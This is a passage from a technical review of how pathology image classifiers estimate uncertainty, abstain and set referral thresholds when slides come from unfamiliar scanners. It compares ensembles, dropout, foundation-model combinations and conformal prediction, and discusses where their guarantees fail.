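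*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) trained classifiers on lung cancers from TCGA and tested them on CPTAC, a separate collection. With SNGP, accuracy per patient was 7.2% higher than with the ordinary network and 4.9% higher than with dropout. These accuracies were measured before any abstention, so they don't show that SNGP would be better at choosing which cases to refer.

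### Abstention learned in training

A developer can also add "refer" to the network's possible outputs. If the training penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a referral, the network learns to refer the kinds of images on which it would otherwise be wrong more than a fifth of the time. It needs only one pass to classify or refer an image. However, it learns when to refer using only images from the source scanners. A new scanner can distort the "refer" output just as it distorts the others, and training does not teach the network to refer an image merely because it looks unfamiliar.

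In evidential deep learning, a related method, the network learns to produce an amount of evidence for each class, and the software adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. With 18 units of evidence for tumour and none for its absence, the probability of tumour is 19/20, or 95%. With no evidence for either class, it is 50%. Ideally, the network would produce less evidence for slides from a new scanner, but it has learned how much to produce only from familiar images. There appears to be no published test of learned abstention on tissue from a scanner known to be absent from training.

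### Eight methods on two unseen scanners

Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*. They trained networks to recognise tumour in tiles from the 50 outlined Camelyon17 slides. They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and variational inference, each alone and as an ensemble of five, and trained every method five times.

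They divided the hospitals in two ways. In the "weak" split, the training hospitals used all three scanners and both test hospitals used the 3DHISTECH device, so only the hospitals were new. In the "strong" split, all the training slides came from the 3DHISTECH device and the test slides came from the Philips and Hamamatsu scanners. Only the strong split tests scanners absent from training, and it changes the hospitals at the same time. The team also kept back two slides from each training hospital to measure performance on familiar scanners.

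On the strong split, the single network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 0.802 on the familiar scanner to 0.740 on the unseen ones, and its ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.038. In the table, "area" means the area under the accuracy–reject curve, which is the average balanced accuracy over all referral rates. The number of predictions for the combined methods is based on the assumption that each of the five networks makes ten.

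| Method | Predictions per tile | Area, familiar scanner | Area, unseen scanners | Balanced accuracy, unseen scanners | ECE, unseen scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.740 | 0.038 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.794 | 0.039 |
| Dropout | 10 | 0.886 | 0.961 | 0.735 | 0.047 |
| Dropout ensemble | 50 | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.766 | 0.045 |
| Augmentation | 10 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.732 | 0.058 |
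| Augmentation ensemble | 50 | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.057 |
| Variational | 10 | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.696 | 0.049 |
| Variational ensemble | 50 | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.749 | 0.061 |

The variational ensemble had the largest area on the unseen scanners but the worst ECE. It ranked tiles well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a laboratory that read its score as the chance of being right would be misled. Augmentation did best on the familiar scanner but lost that advantage on the unseen ones, so a developer who chose a method using only familiar slides would have picked one of the weaker options.

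Every area is larger on the unseen scanners because one of the two test hospitals has slides with unusually large tumours, which fill many of the tiles completely. The networks are most confident on such tiles and usually right. They are least certain at the edges of tumours, where a tile contains both kinds of tissue and the outline may be inaccurate. For the single network, the area was 0.954 at the hospital with the large tumours and 0.893 at the other, which is below the 0.906 on the familiar scanner.

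The areas pool all tiles, so a slide with a large tumour counts for more than one with a small deposit. For balanced accuracy and ECE, Mehrtens and colleagues calculated a value for each slide and took the median, so each slide counts once. This is why the areas can rise while balanced accuracy falls. The areas are useful for comparing methods on the same tiles, but not for measuring how much the scanner harms performance.

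The results on the weak split also suggest that the scanner doesn't explain the whole loss. The hospitals in that split were new but the scanner was familiar, and the single network's balanced accuracy still fell from 0.855 to 0.696, a bigger drop than on the strong split. ECE rose only from 0.026 to 0.032. The dropout ensemble had the best area on the new hospitals, 0.949, and the augmentation ensemble had the worst, 0.928.

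Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles because they usually did better than the corresponding single versions, but say that no method was best throughout. Their additional test weakens the case for ensembles a little. They held out each of five hospitals in turn and ranked the eight methods by area, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 2.4 for the single network, 3.2 for the ordinary ensemble and 4.8 for the variational ensemble. Only two of the five rounds held out a scanner. The variational ensemble came first in one of them and sixth in the other, where the single network came first. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, but this inconsistency makes the variational ensemble a risky default.

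The team also compared ways of turning repeated predictions into a score. In most cases on the strong split, the confidence of the averaged prediction gave slightly larger areas than the variance did. For the ordinary ensemble at the harder test hospital, the areas were 0.932 for confidence and 0.928 for variance. Referring the least confident 20% of tiles brought most of the improvement, although a laboratory cannot refer individual tiles.

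Mehrtens and colleagues also tested whole slides, predicting microsatellite instability in 322 colorectal cancers from TCGA and holding out the 60 slides from two American hospitals. Averaging the most confident 1% of tile predictions gave an AUC of 0.62, while a model that learned which tiles to weight gave 0.72. Abstaining on uncertain slides raised the accuracy of the better model. Using an ensemble of five improved the results further, but dropout did not.

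This evidence is encouraging but limited. The split was by hospital, and nobody checked whether the scanners were absent from training. Of the 322 tumours, 59 have the defect, so a test set with the same mix would contain about 11 with it. Calling every slide negative would then be 82% accurate, and the accuracy curve could rise simply because the software refers most of the positive slides.

### A Swedish test favours the simple score

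*Generalisation effects* compares dropout, augmentation and ensembles with a single network's softmax score. The researchers trained on Dutch lymph-node slides and measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones on Dutch tiles and then on tiles from a Swedish centre. An AUC of 1 would mean every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one. The table shows the results for a decision cut-off of 0.5, using the averaged prediction as the score.

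| Method | Predictions per tile | Dutch tiles | Swedish tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Augmentation | 50 | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Dropout | 50 | 0.626 | 0.622 |

The ensemble's advantage over the single network shrank from 0.020 to 0.012 at the new centre. Dropout was far worse than the single network in both countries but performed reasonably well in the Camelyon17 benchmark, possibly because the Swedish team used dropout in only one layer and switched off half its units, while Mehrtens and colleagues used a milder version throughout the network. The scanners were only partly new, and the hospital and country changed too.

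With two classes, the averaged prediction and entropy must put the tiles in the same order, so their AUCs should be identical, as they are on the Dutch tiles. On the Swedish tiles, however, the researchers report AUCs of 0.791 for the ensemble's averaged prediction and 0.766 for its entropy, and they conclude that only the averaged prediction keeps its advantage at a new centre. The difference must come from rounding or a calculation error, so it is no reason to avoid entropy.

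A confidence score can also look better when the classifier is worse. On Dutch tiles, raising the decision cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 87.5% but raised the single network's AUC for detecting errors from 0.723 to 0.879. The higher cut-off probably turned many tumour tiles with middling probabilities into errors, which a confidence score can easily detect. The hard errors, tumours to which the network gives almost no probability, were present at both cut-offs.

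The confidence scores also did badly at detecting errors on lobular cancer, the hardest type for the classifier. At a cut-off of 0.5, the ensemble's AUC for detecting errors was 0.678 on tiles from lobular cancer, compared with 0.842 for ductal cancer.

### Disagreement between foundation models

An ensemble can also combine different foundation models. Thiringer and colleagues found that these models differ in how strongly the scanner affects their features. A new scanner might therefore lead them to different answers, but they might still make the same mistake if they were all trained on similar slides.

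*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) combines five foundation models in a system called DICE. Each has its own small model that predicts a label for the slide. DICE averages the five predictions and uses the entropy of the average as its score. During training, it penalises the small models for disagreeing with one another. This penalty could remove the disagreement that should reveal an unreliable answer, and the team acknowledges that too much alignment can make the uncertainty estimates worse.

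On prostate biopsies from the public PANDA collection, wrongly graded slides had higher entropy than correctly graded ones in about 82% of pairs, more than with any rival method. When the team trained on Camelyon16 and tested on Camelyon17, a version of DICE that aligns predictions but not features reached 83%. Camelyon16 contains 3DHISTECH and Hamamatsu scans, so at most the Philips slides came from a new scanner, and slides from that scanner may have been in the foundation models' pretraining data.

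The rival methods each used a single foundation model, while DICE used five. A fair comparison would use five foundation models whose small models were trained separately and then averaged. Tchokponhoue and colleagues built that system but left it out of the uncertainty tests. The quality of its predicted probabilities was close to DICE's on both Camelyon collections, though worse on PANDA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using several foundation models, with or without DICE's special training.

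The same experiments include SNGP and evidential learning, and neither was dependable across datasets. SNGP had the best F1 score of the single-model methods on PANDA (74.4%) but the worst on Camelyon17 (69.1%, against about 80% for the others). Evidential learning did the reverse, with 61.4% on PANDA and 80.2% on Camelyon17.

DICE takes 345 seconds per slide on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 153 seconds for one foundation model. Cutting the slide into tiles takes 107 seconds in both cases, and extracting features takes most of the rest. The small model that receives these features needs less than a hundredth of a second. Running five small models on top of one foundation model would add almost no time, but all five would receive the same distorted features from a new scanner.

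Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, propose a score called CALIFUSE that needs no joint training. Half of the score comes from the pooled prediction of three to five foundation models, and the other half from how similar their predictions are across different parts of the slide. If all the models choose the same label, the pooled prediction is that of the most confident model. If only some agree, it is the average of the predictions of the two most confident models in the majority.

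This rule could be risky on a new scanner. If three of five models call a slide "tumour", two of them with 99% probability, the pooled prediction is 99% even if the other two models call it "no tumour". Those two models can lower the score only through the half of it that compares parts of the slide. Shen and colleagues note that this half also reacts to ordinary variation within a slide, such as a small tumour surrounded by normal tissue.

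On seven classification tasks, mostly tumour types, CALIFUSE had a lower AURC than both the best single foundation model and plain averaging, whether it combined three, four or five models. With five models, its AURC on a set of 30 brain tumour types was 0.110, compared with 0.166 for the best single model and 0.174 for averaging. Its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.209 for the best single model. For kidney cancer, averaging had a lower ECE than CALIFUSE, 0.034 against 0.042.

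Plain averaging does worse here than it might because the team averaged each model's confidence as well as the probabilities. If one model is 99% sure of "tumour" and another is 99% sure of "no tumour", the average confidence is 99%, although the average probability of tumour is 50%. An ordinary ensemble would use the 50% and refer the slide. None of the seven tasks held out a scanner. Five used cross-validation within TCGA, and two used the standard split of one brain tumour collection.

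### When more referrals make the answers worse

*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports the worst documented failure, which involved photographs of the retina. The researchers trained a network on American images to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) and tested it on images from India. The cameras changed, but so did the patients, image quality and mix of disease.

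The team referred the images with the highest entropy first. The AUC was 0.94 without referral, but it fell to 0.91 on the half of the images with the lowest entropy and to 0.82 on the 30% with the lowest entropy. Accuracy also fell at some high referral rates, but less sharply, and it averaged 0.90 over all referral rates, compared with 0.86 without referral. On American images, referral improved both measures on average.

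The cause was a group of healthy eyes that the network confidently called diseased. Some of these false alarms had higher confidence than any healthy eye that it classified correctly. As the referral rate rises, the correctly classified healthy eyes go to the doctor and the false alarms remain. Invented figures show why this hurts AUC more than accuracy:

| Images the software still answers | Diseased, right | Healthy, right | Healthy, wrong | Accuracy | AUC |
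|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 30 | 16 | 4 | 92% | 0.90 |
| 30 of 100 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 87% | 0.67 |

The AUC column is based on the assumption that the false alarms score about as high as the diseased eyes. AUC compares diseased eyes with healthy ones, and by the bottom row most of the remaining healthy eyes are false alarms.

A scanner could cause the same problem by adding a constant to the log-odds of tumour. The software would then refer benign slides that it classified correctly and fail to refer benign slides that it now confidently calls malignant.

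More elaborate scores did not prevent the failure. With Monte Carlo dropout, the AUC averaged over all referral rates was 0.86, compared with 0.96 without referral. The team also tried REMEDIS, which trains the network first to classify ordinary photographs, then to match altered copies of the same unlabelled medical image, and finally to detect the disease from labelled images. With REMEDIS, the average AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.95 without referral. The matching stage included unlabelled images from India, so the cameras weren't entirely new to the network. Even so, its features differed more between the two countries than between healthy and diseased eyes. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the matching task encourages the network to separate images by contrast and resolution. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* reports the same kind of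 collapse with other Bayesian networks.

To address this, Srivastava and colleagues replace the matching task with one in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image, and combine it with a different referral rule applied after training. They report gains typically above 10% over the baseline. If the new task also uses unlabelled target images, a laboratory would have to collect some from its scanner and have the network retrained before using the network. The method was developed for eye and chest images, and its value for tissue is unknown.

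### Which score to use

For most tissue classifiers, the best score to start with is the distance between a single network's prediction and the decision cut-off. It requires no extra computation, and no alternative has consistently beaten it on unfamiliar slides. Developers should use a score that needs more computation only if it performs better when they hold out each source scanner in turn.

An ordinary ensemble of five networks is the most promising upgrade, mainly because it makes the classifier more dependable. On the unseen scanners in the Camelyon17 benchmark, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.740 to 0.794. The middle half of the five training runs spanned 0.07 for the single network and less than 0.001 for the ensemble, so a single network's accuracy depends much more on which training run a laboratory happens to install. Where a foundation model supplies the features, an ensemble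 of five small models is a good first step because it takes little computing time. Combining several foundation models takes more than twice as much computing time per slide and still needs testing on a scanner that none of them was trained on.

Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference have been too erratic to recommend as defaults. A distance score is better for flagging a whole batch of slides than for choosing which slides to refer, and a laboratory can run one alongside the confidence score.

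Whichever score the developer chooses, the test should include separate risk–coverage curves for positive and negative answers. Nearly all the confident errors in the retinal images were false alarms. A combined curve can hide this pattern when most positive answers are right. If the error rate among positive answers rises as the software refers more cases, a stricter threshold will not make those answers safer.

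## Setting the threshold, and why its guarantee can fail on a new scanner

Developers usually set the abstention threshold before installation, using slides from the scanners used in training. Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee about errors, but it holds only if future slides resemble those used to set the threshold.

### Fixing the coverage or the error rate

The simplest method fixes coverage, the share of slides the classifier answers. To answer 80% of slides, a developer sorts 1,000 source slides by confidence and places the threshold just above the 200th lowest score. This requires no diagnoses, so a laboratory can reset the threshold for its own scanner using a few hundred slides. But the method controls only how many slides are left for pathologists. If the classifier is often wrong on the new scanner and is no less confident on the slides it gets wrong, its error rate on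 the 80% it answers will be about the same as if it had answered every slide.

A developer who wants to control errors can look for the lowest threshold at which selective risk on the source slides stays under a limit, say 2%. The risk measured on a sample can be too low by luck, and picking the threshold that only just passes favours lucky results. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the measured risk. With k errors in m answers, the bound is the error rate e that solves

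Σ C(m, j) · eʲ · (1 − e)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is e, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With 16 errors in 800 answers, the measured risk is 2%, but the bound at δ = 5% is 3.0%. The bound would fall to 2% only with 9 or fewer errors in the 800 answers.

Each threshold the developer tests is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of thresholds they test. Their search halves the range of candidates at each step, which takes ten steps for 1,000 slides. With a total δ of 5%, each step gets 0.5%, and a threshold that answers 800 slides passes only if at most 6 answers are wrong. The chance that the final threshold has a true selective risk above 2% is then at most 5%.

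Such bounds need many labelled cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calculated a similar bound for tumour tiles from Camelyon17. Referring more tiles raised the accuracy they could guarantee only until too few answers remained to estimate it well. Using 10,000 calibration tiles instead of 1,000 also raised the guaranteed accuracy. Tiles from one slide tend to share errors, so a guarantee for whole slides would require more data than one would expect from these tile counts.

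### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a different question: if this slide showed cancer, how unusual would it be among slides known to show cancer? The software asks this for every possible label and keeps the labels that are not too unusual. It needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), such as one minus the probability that the classifier gives to label y. It also needs n calibration slides with known diagnoses, each with a score sᵢ for its true label. The conformal p-value of a label is

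p(y) = (1 + number of calibration slides with sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) ÷ (n + 1)

The software keeps every label with a p-value above α, the tolerated error rate. The confidence level is 1 − α.

Suppose a developer has 99 calibration slides with cancer, and a new slide has a cancer probability of 0.10. If three of the 99 had a cancer probability of 0.10 or lower, the p-value for "cancer" is 4/100. This is below α = 5%, so the software drops "cancer". If "benign" remains, it reports "benign". If both labels remain, or neither does, it refers the slide.

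The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration slides and the new slide were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the new slide shows cancer, its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The software wrongly drops "cancer" only if the slide is among the five most unusual, which happens 5% of the time. This argument holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or useless.

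The guarantee limits the share of all slides for which the set of labels omits the true one, so even a useless classifier can meet it. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90% on a task with two labels, where the software abstains by giving both. It could give the right label on 80% of slides, both labels on 10% and the wrong label on 10%, so that one answer in nine is wrong. Or it could give both labels on 90% and the wrong label on 10%, so that every answer is wrong. They conclude that developers shouldn't use conformal prediction to decide which cases to answer. This is sound advice for a laboratory that wants to limit selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong. But the guarantee does limit the generalised risk, the share of all slides received that get a wrong answer, to α.

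A guarantee over all slides can also hide poor coverage of one diagnosis. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) tested classifiers of skin photographs on an outside collection. With one conformal method, the label sets contained the true diagnosis for 96.4% of accepted images overall, but only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. Calibrating each class separately, as in the example with 99 cancers, prevents this on familiar data. It requires enough calibration slides of every class, since a class with n of them can't produce a p-value below 1/(n + 1).

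### One threshold, two new scanners

A new scanner breaks exchangeability when it changes the scores. In the cancer example, suppose the software drops "cancer" whenever its probability is below 0.20, and a new scanner lowers the log-odds of cancer by 0.5. Cancers that used to score below 0.29 now score below 0.20. If 12% of cancers used to score below 0.29, the software now drops the right label for that 12% while still reporting 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound fails for the same reason, because it assumes that each new slide is another draw from the source slides.

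The guarantee can fail in two very different ways. In this invented example, a developer sets a threshold using slides from the source scanner, and two laboratories with different new scanners apply it unchanged to 1,000 slides each.

| | Source scanner | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides answered | 800 | 450 | 880 |
| Slides referred | 200 | 550 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 9 | 79 |
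| Selective risk | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Scanner A lowers the software's confidence, perhaps because its images are slightly blurred. The answers are as reliable as before, but pathologists receive almost three times as many referrals and will notice within days. Scanner B raises the software's confidence, including on slides it gets wrong. Referrals fall by 40%, which the staff may welcome. Nobody can detect the 79 errors among the 880 answers without checking the diagnoses of those slides, because the software's output alone is consistent with any number of errors from 0 to 880.

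The rise in coverage from 80% to 88% is a possible sign of the problem, but patients whose tissue is easier to classify could also cause it. Resetting the threshold to bring coverage back to 80% would not solve the problem. If the errors are spread evenly over the answers, 72 of the 79 errors would remain. A new scanner could also make the answers worse without changing coverage.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a case like scanner B, but with patient records instead of images. When kidney disease models were applied to a new collection of hospital records, two of them gave a single label to 99% or 100% of patients. This looks decisive, but the label sets contained the true diagnosis for only about 24% of patients, against a target of 90%. The paper recommends using conformal coverage as an immediate alarm for this kind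 of change. That works well only where the true diagnoses arrive quickly, because calculating coverage requires them.

Extra referrals don't prove that the remaining answers are safe. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that label sets at an outside hospital were larger, but many more of them missed the true label.

*Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* applied one decision cut-off to 323 lung specimens, each scanned on six scanners. Results from five of the six agreed on 90.4% of specimens. Results at two magnifications on a single scanner agreed on 92.9%, so a large part of the disagreement may arise even without a new scanner. The software didn't abstain, but an abstention threshold is also a fixed cut-off, so slides could cross it in the same way.

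### Lung cancer thresholds that held up

Some thresholds still work at new hospitals. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal and colleagues trained their lung cancer software on 941 TCGA slides to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. They set their thresholds using only the training slides, objecting that earlier researchers had chosen thresholds after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the test data.

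The software predicts each tile 30 times with dropout and uses the spread of the predictions as the tile's uncertainty. It discards tiles whose uncertainty exceeds one threshold, averages the predictions and uncertainties of the rest, and abstains if the slide's average uncertainty exceeds a second threshold. To set both thresholds, the team split the training slides into five parts and held out each part in turn. In each round, they chose the values that best separated wrong predictions from right ones, measured by sensitivity plus specificity. This procedure doesn't guarantee any particular coverage or error rate, so both can only be measured on outside data.

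| Test set | Patients | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy of confident answers | Patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, several institutions | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |

The accuracies are for the software trained on all 941 slides. The share of patients answered is a range across versions trained on different numbers of slides, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the accuracies. The team says about a quarter of predictions in this task have low confidence. At the Mayo Clinic, a perfect score on 71% to 95% of patients means 132 to 176 correct answers, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

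Part of the gain may come from discarding uncertain tiles rather than abstaining on patients, because the software without abstention used all the tiles. The benefit also disappeared in cross-validation when one cancer type was ten times as common as the other in the training data.

On cancers from other organs, the thresholds performed more as they had on scanner A. The software classified 66% of 700 squamous cell cancers and was right on 99.8% of those it classified. It classified 59% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas and was right on 95.2% of those, compared with 76.3% without abstention. These results are encouraging for thresholds fixed in advance, but they can't isolate the scanner's effect because the hospitals and patients changed as well.

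### Prostate biopsies on familiar scanners

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) isolated the scanner as a variable in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their slides came mainly from STHLM3, a prostate cancer screening trial in Stockholm. They trained networks on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 for conformal calibration, which they did separately for benign and cancerous biopsies. The scanners were a Hamamatsu C9600-12 and an Aperio AT2.

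On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the software without abstention made 14 errors (10 missed cancers and 4 false alarms). With conformal prediction at a stated confidence of 99.9%, it referred 175 biopsies and made one error, a missed cancer, on the other 619. Coverage was therefore 78%, and selective risk was 0.16%. Of the 354 cancers, the software referred 50 and missed one of the other 304, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.6% on the share it misses. The true limit is higher because the biopsies came from only 123 men.

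The stated 99.9% confidence is hard to reconcile with the size of the calibration set. To reach it, the software can drop a label only when the label's p-value is 0.1% or less. Even with all 837 biopsies pooled, the standard p-value can't fall below 1/838, or 0.12%. Calibrating by class raises that minimum to 1/472 (0.21%) for the 471 benign biopsies and 1/367 (0.27%) for the 366 cancers. With these p-values, the software could never have dropped a label and would have referred all 794 biopsies.

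The definition of the p-value in the methods section may explain this. The p-value is the proportion of calibration observations with more extreme scores, without the added 1 in the numerator and denominator, so it can be zero. The software would then drop "cancer" whenever a biopsy looked less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers, and any confidence level from 99.8% upwards would give the same referrals. Readers can check this inference against the published code, *heolss/Conformal_analyses*.

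If it is right, the guarantee is weaker than stated. Under exchangeability, a new cancer has a 1/367 chance of being the most extreme of 367, so the data support 99.7% confidence for cancers and, by the same calculation, 99.8% for benign biopsies. The results fit these figures equally well, since they predict about one missed cancer and one false alarm, and the software made one error in total. A 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 calibration biopsies of each class.

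Mehrtens and colleagues list this study among those that misuse conformal prediction to select answers, and its grading results support their warning. At 67% confidence, total grading errors on the 354 cancers fell from 117 to 98. But errors on the 172 cancers of the lowest grade rose from 26 to 49, because the method set the same target error rate for every grade and the classifier's error rate on the lowest grade had been below that target. Raising the confidence level to 85% for the lowest grade alone cut errors in that grade to 20.

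### The same biopsies on an unfamiliar scanner

Olsson and colleagues tested the effect of changing scanners with 449 biopsies scanned on both devices. They trained the software on 2,152 Aperio images and tested it on the Hamamatsu scans, then did the reverse, training on 4,078 Hamamatsu images. When the training and test scanners matched, the error bound held. When software trained on Aperio images was tested on the Hamamatsu scans, at every confidence level the label sets omitted the true diagnosis more often than allowed. Because both scanners imaged the same biopsies, the change of scanner alone was enough to invalidate the guarantee.

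The team also tested biopsies from other laboratories and a set of rare tissue types that are hard for pathologists.

| Biopsies | What was new | Errors without abstention | Errors with abstention | Referrals | Biopsies needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 794, STHLM3 | Nothing | 14 | 1 | 175 | – |
| 449, scanned twice | Scanner | No count | No count | No count | 49 |
| 330, Karolinska | Scanner and laboratory | No count | No count | No count | 10 |
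| 1,220, Stavanger | Scanner, laboratory and grading pathologist | No count | No count | No count | 12 |
| 179, rare tissue | Tissue type | 44 | 3 | 143 | – |

For the three test sets with a new scanner, the main article plots error rates but doesn't give counts of errors or referrals. This is a serious gap because, without the counts, readers can't tell whether the software failed as with scanner A or as with scanner B. A prediction set that omits the true label may contain only the wrong label, which produces a wrong answer, or it may be empty, which produces a referral.

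For rare tissue, the error rate across all biopsies can be much lower than the error rate among those the software answers. The paper reports a 2% error rate, from three errors in 179 biopsies, but the software answered only 36 of them, so 8% of its answers were wrong. Of 108 benign biopsies that resemble cancer, it referred 106 and misdiagnosed the other two.

### Detecting a changed scanner

Olsson and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect a change. The test measures the largest gap, across all possible values, between the share of calibration results at or below a value and the share of new results at or below it. The team repeatedly drew samples of increasing size and estimated that they needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 or 12 when the laboratory changed too.

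According to the article, the test compares predictions, so a laboratory could run it without diagnoses. But predictions depend on the patients as well as the scanner. Only 20% of the twice-scanned biopsies were benign, compared with 56% of the main calibration set. A test on raw predictions would detect such a difference even if the scanner were the same. If the team instead compared values calculated from the true diagnoses, the case mix would matter much less, but a laboratory would need those diagnoses before running the test.

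Small samples can reveal only large changes. With m new slides and n calibration slides, the gap must exceed about

1.36 × √(1/m + 1/n)

to be significant at the 5% level. With 49 new slides and 837 calibration slides, that is 20 percentage points. Scanner B changes the share of slides below the confidence threshold from 20% to 12%, a gap of only 8 points. If the curves differ no more than that elsewhere, the laboratory would need about 400 slides to detect the change, and by then the software would have given around 30 wrong answers.

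Detecting a change doesn't show that it is harmful. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, two other tests detected a shift in every task, including those where conformal coverage held and those where it collapsed. A positive result is a good reason to check diagnoses on the new scanner, but a negative result from 49 slides is weak grounds for skipping that check.

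### Weighting the calibration slides

If the new scanner changes only how common different kinds of images are, weighting can restore the conformal guarantee. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe the standard correction, which gives each calibration slide the weight

w(x) = how common images like x are on the target scanner ÷ how common they are on the source scanner

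If blurred slides make up 10% of source images and 30% of target images, each blurred calibration slide gets a weight of 3. The p-value is then a ratio of summed weights instead of slide counts, and the new slide's weight replaces the 1 in the numerator and denominator.

The correction assumes that every kind of image the target scanner produces also occurs on the source scanner, and that an image of a given kind is equally likely to show cancer whichever scanner produced it.

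Overlap between slide scanners is doubtful, and no published study appears to have tested it for this purpose. In the PLISM data, tile features from different scanners formed separate clusters. If software can always identify the scanner that produced an image, no source image can substitute for a target image. The new slide's weight then becomes infinite relative to the others, every label gets a p-value of 1, and the software refers every slide. That would at least be safe, but in practice developers have to estimate the weights, and an estimate can be finite and wrong.

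A developer can create overlap by describing each image with fewer numbers, such as average colour or just the predicted probability of cancer. But this undermines the other assumption. After the shift of 0.5 in log-odds, a slide from the new scanner with a predicted probability of 0.20 has the same chance of cancer as a source slide with a predicted probability of 0.29. Weighting by predicted probability would therefore match it with the wrong source slides.

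Even with some overlap, a few calibration slides may receive most of the weight. If 10 of 837 slides have nearly all the weight and the new slide's weight is similar to each of theirs, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/11, so the software can't reach even 95% confidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends weighting for brain images from different MRI machines. But weighting did not help when *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a classifier of pancreatic cancer subtypes to a new group of patients. Conformal coverage was 84.7% both with and without weights, against a target of 95%.

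*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance and bounds how much coverage can be lost. This suits gradual drift, where recent cases can count more than old ones, but when a new scanner arrives, a laboratory may have no labelled cases from it to weight more heavily.

Correia and Louizos learn the weights from unlabelled target images. They don't know the true label's nonconformity score, but it must lie between the smallest and largest scores of all the possible labels. This gives an upper bound on how far conformal coverage can have moved, and they choose the weights that minimise that bound.

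With two labels, the limit is weakest when the software is most confident. If the software gives cancer a probability of 95%, the true label's score is either 0.05 or 0.95, so the limit rules out very little. Correia and Louizos also give a tighter limit, which assumes that the classifier is somewhere between perfectly informative and uninformative about the labels. This assumption usually held in their experiments, but a classifier that is confidently wrong on a new scanner could violate it. They tested the method on digitally damaged photographs and wildlife camera images, not tissue.

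### Abstaining when anything may have changed

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a theory of how software could be safe without any assumption about how the images changed. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) summarises the theory and extends it to sequences of decisions. The developer has labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. The software should rarely abstain on source cases and rarely give a wrong answer on target cases, but the theory doesn't guarantee how many target cases it will answer.

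The method looks for different classifiers that all fit the source labels. Suppose one recognises tumours by the shape of the nuclei and another by a colour that only the source scanner gives them. Both are right on every source slide, so the source data can't show which one to trust. On the new scanner they disagree, and the software abstains wherever they do. An ordinary ensemble also relies on disagreement, but its networks differ only by chance. This method uses unlabelled cases from the new scanner to choose classifiers that disagree where the answer is doubtful.

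The guarantee requires that at least one classifier in the set considered labels slides from both scanners correctly. Goel and colleagues show that their version weakens gradually when this is only roughly true, which matters in pathology because experts disagree about some slides. The number of cases required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers. This is manageable for a short list of simple rules, but a large neural network can represent so many alternative classifiers that one of them will fit all the source slides and label almost any target slide differently from the trained classifier.

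A laboratory can easily meet the requirement for unlabelled target data by scanning a few hundred slides before relying on the software. The theory doesn't assume that source and target images overlap, but Goel and colleagues note that the software must abstain where they have nothing in common. At best, the method would make scanner B equivalent to scanner A. It doesn't appear to have been tested on tissue slides.

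### Setting the threshold again

The more practical solution is to set the threshold on labelled images from the new scanner, which a laboratory can get by rescanning old slides with known diagnoses. Exchangeability holds again if future patients resemble the old ones.

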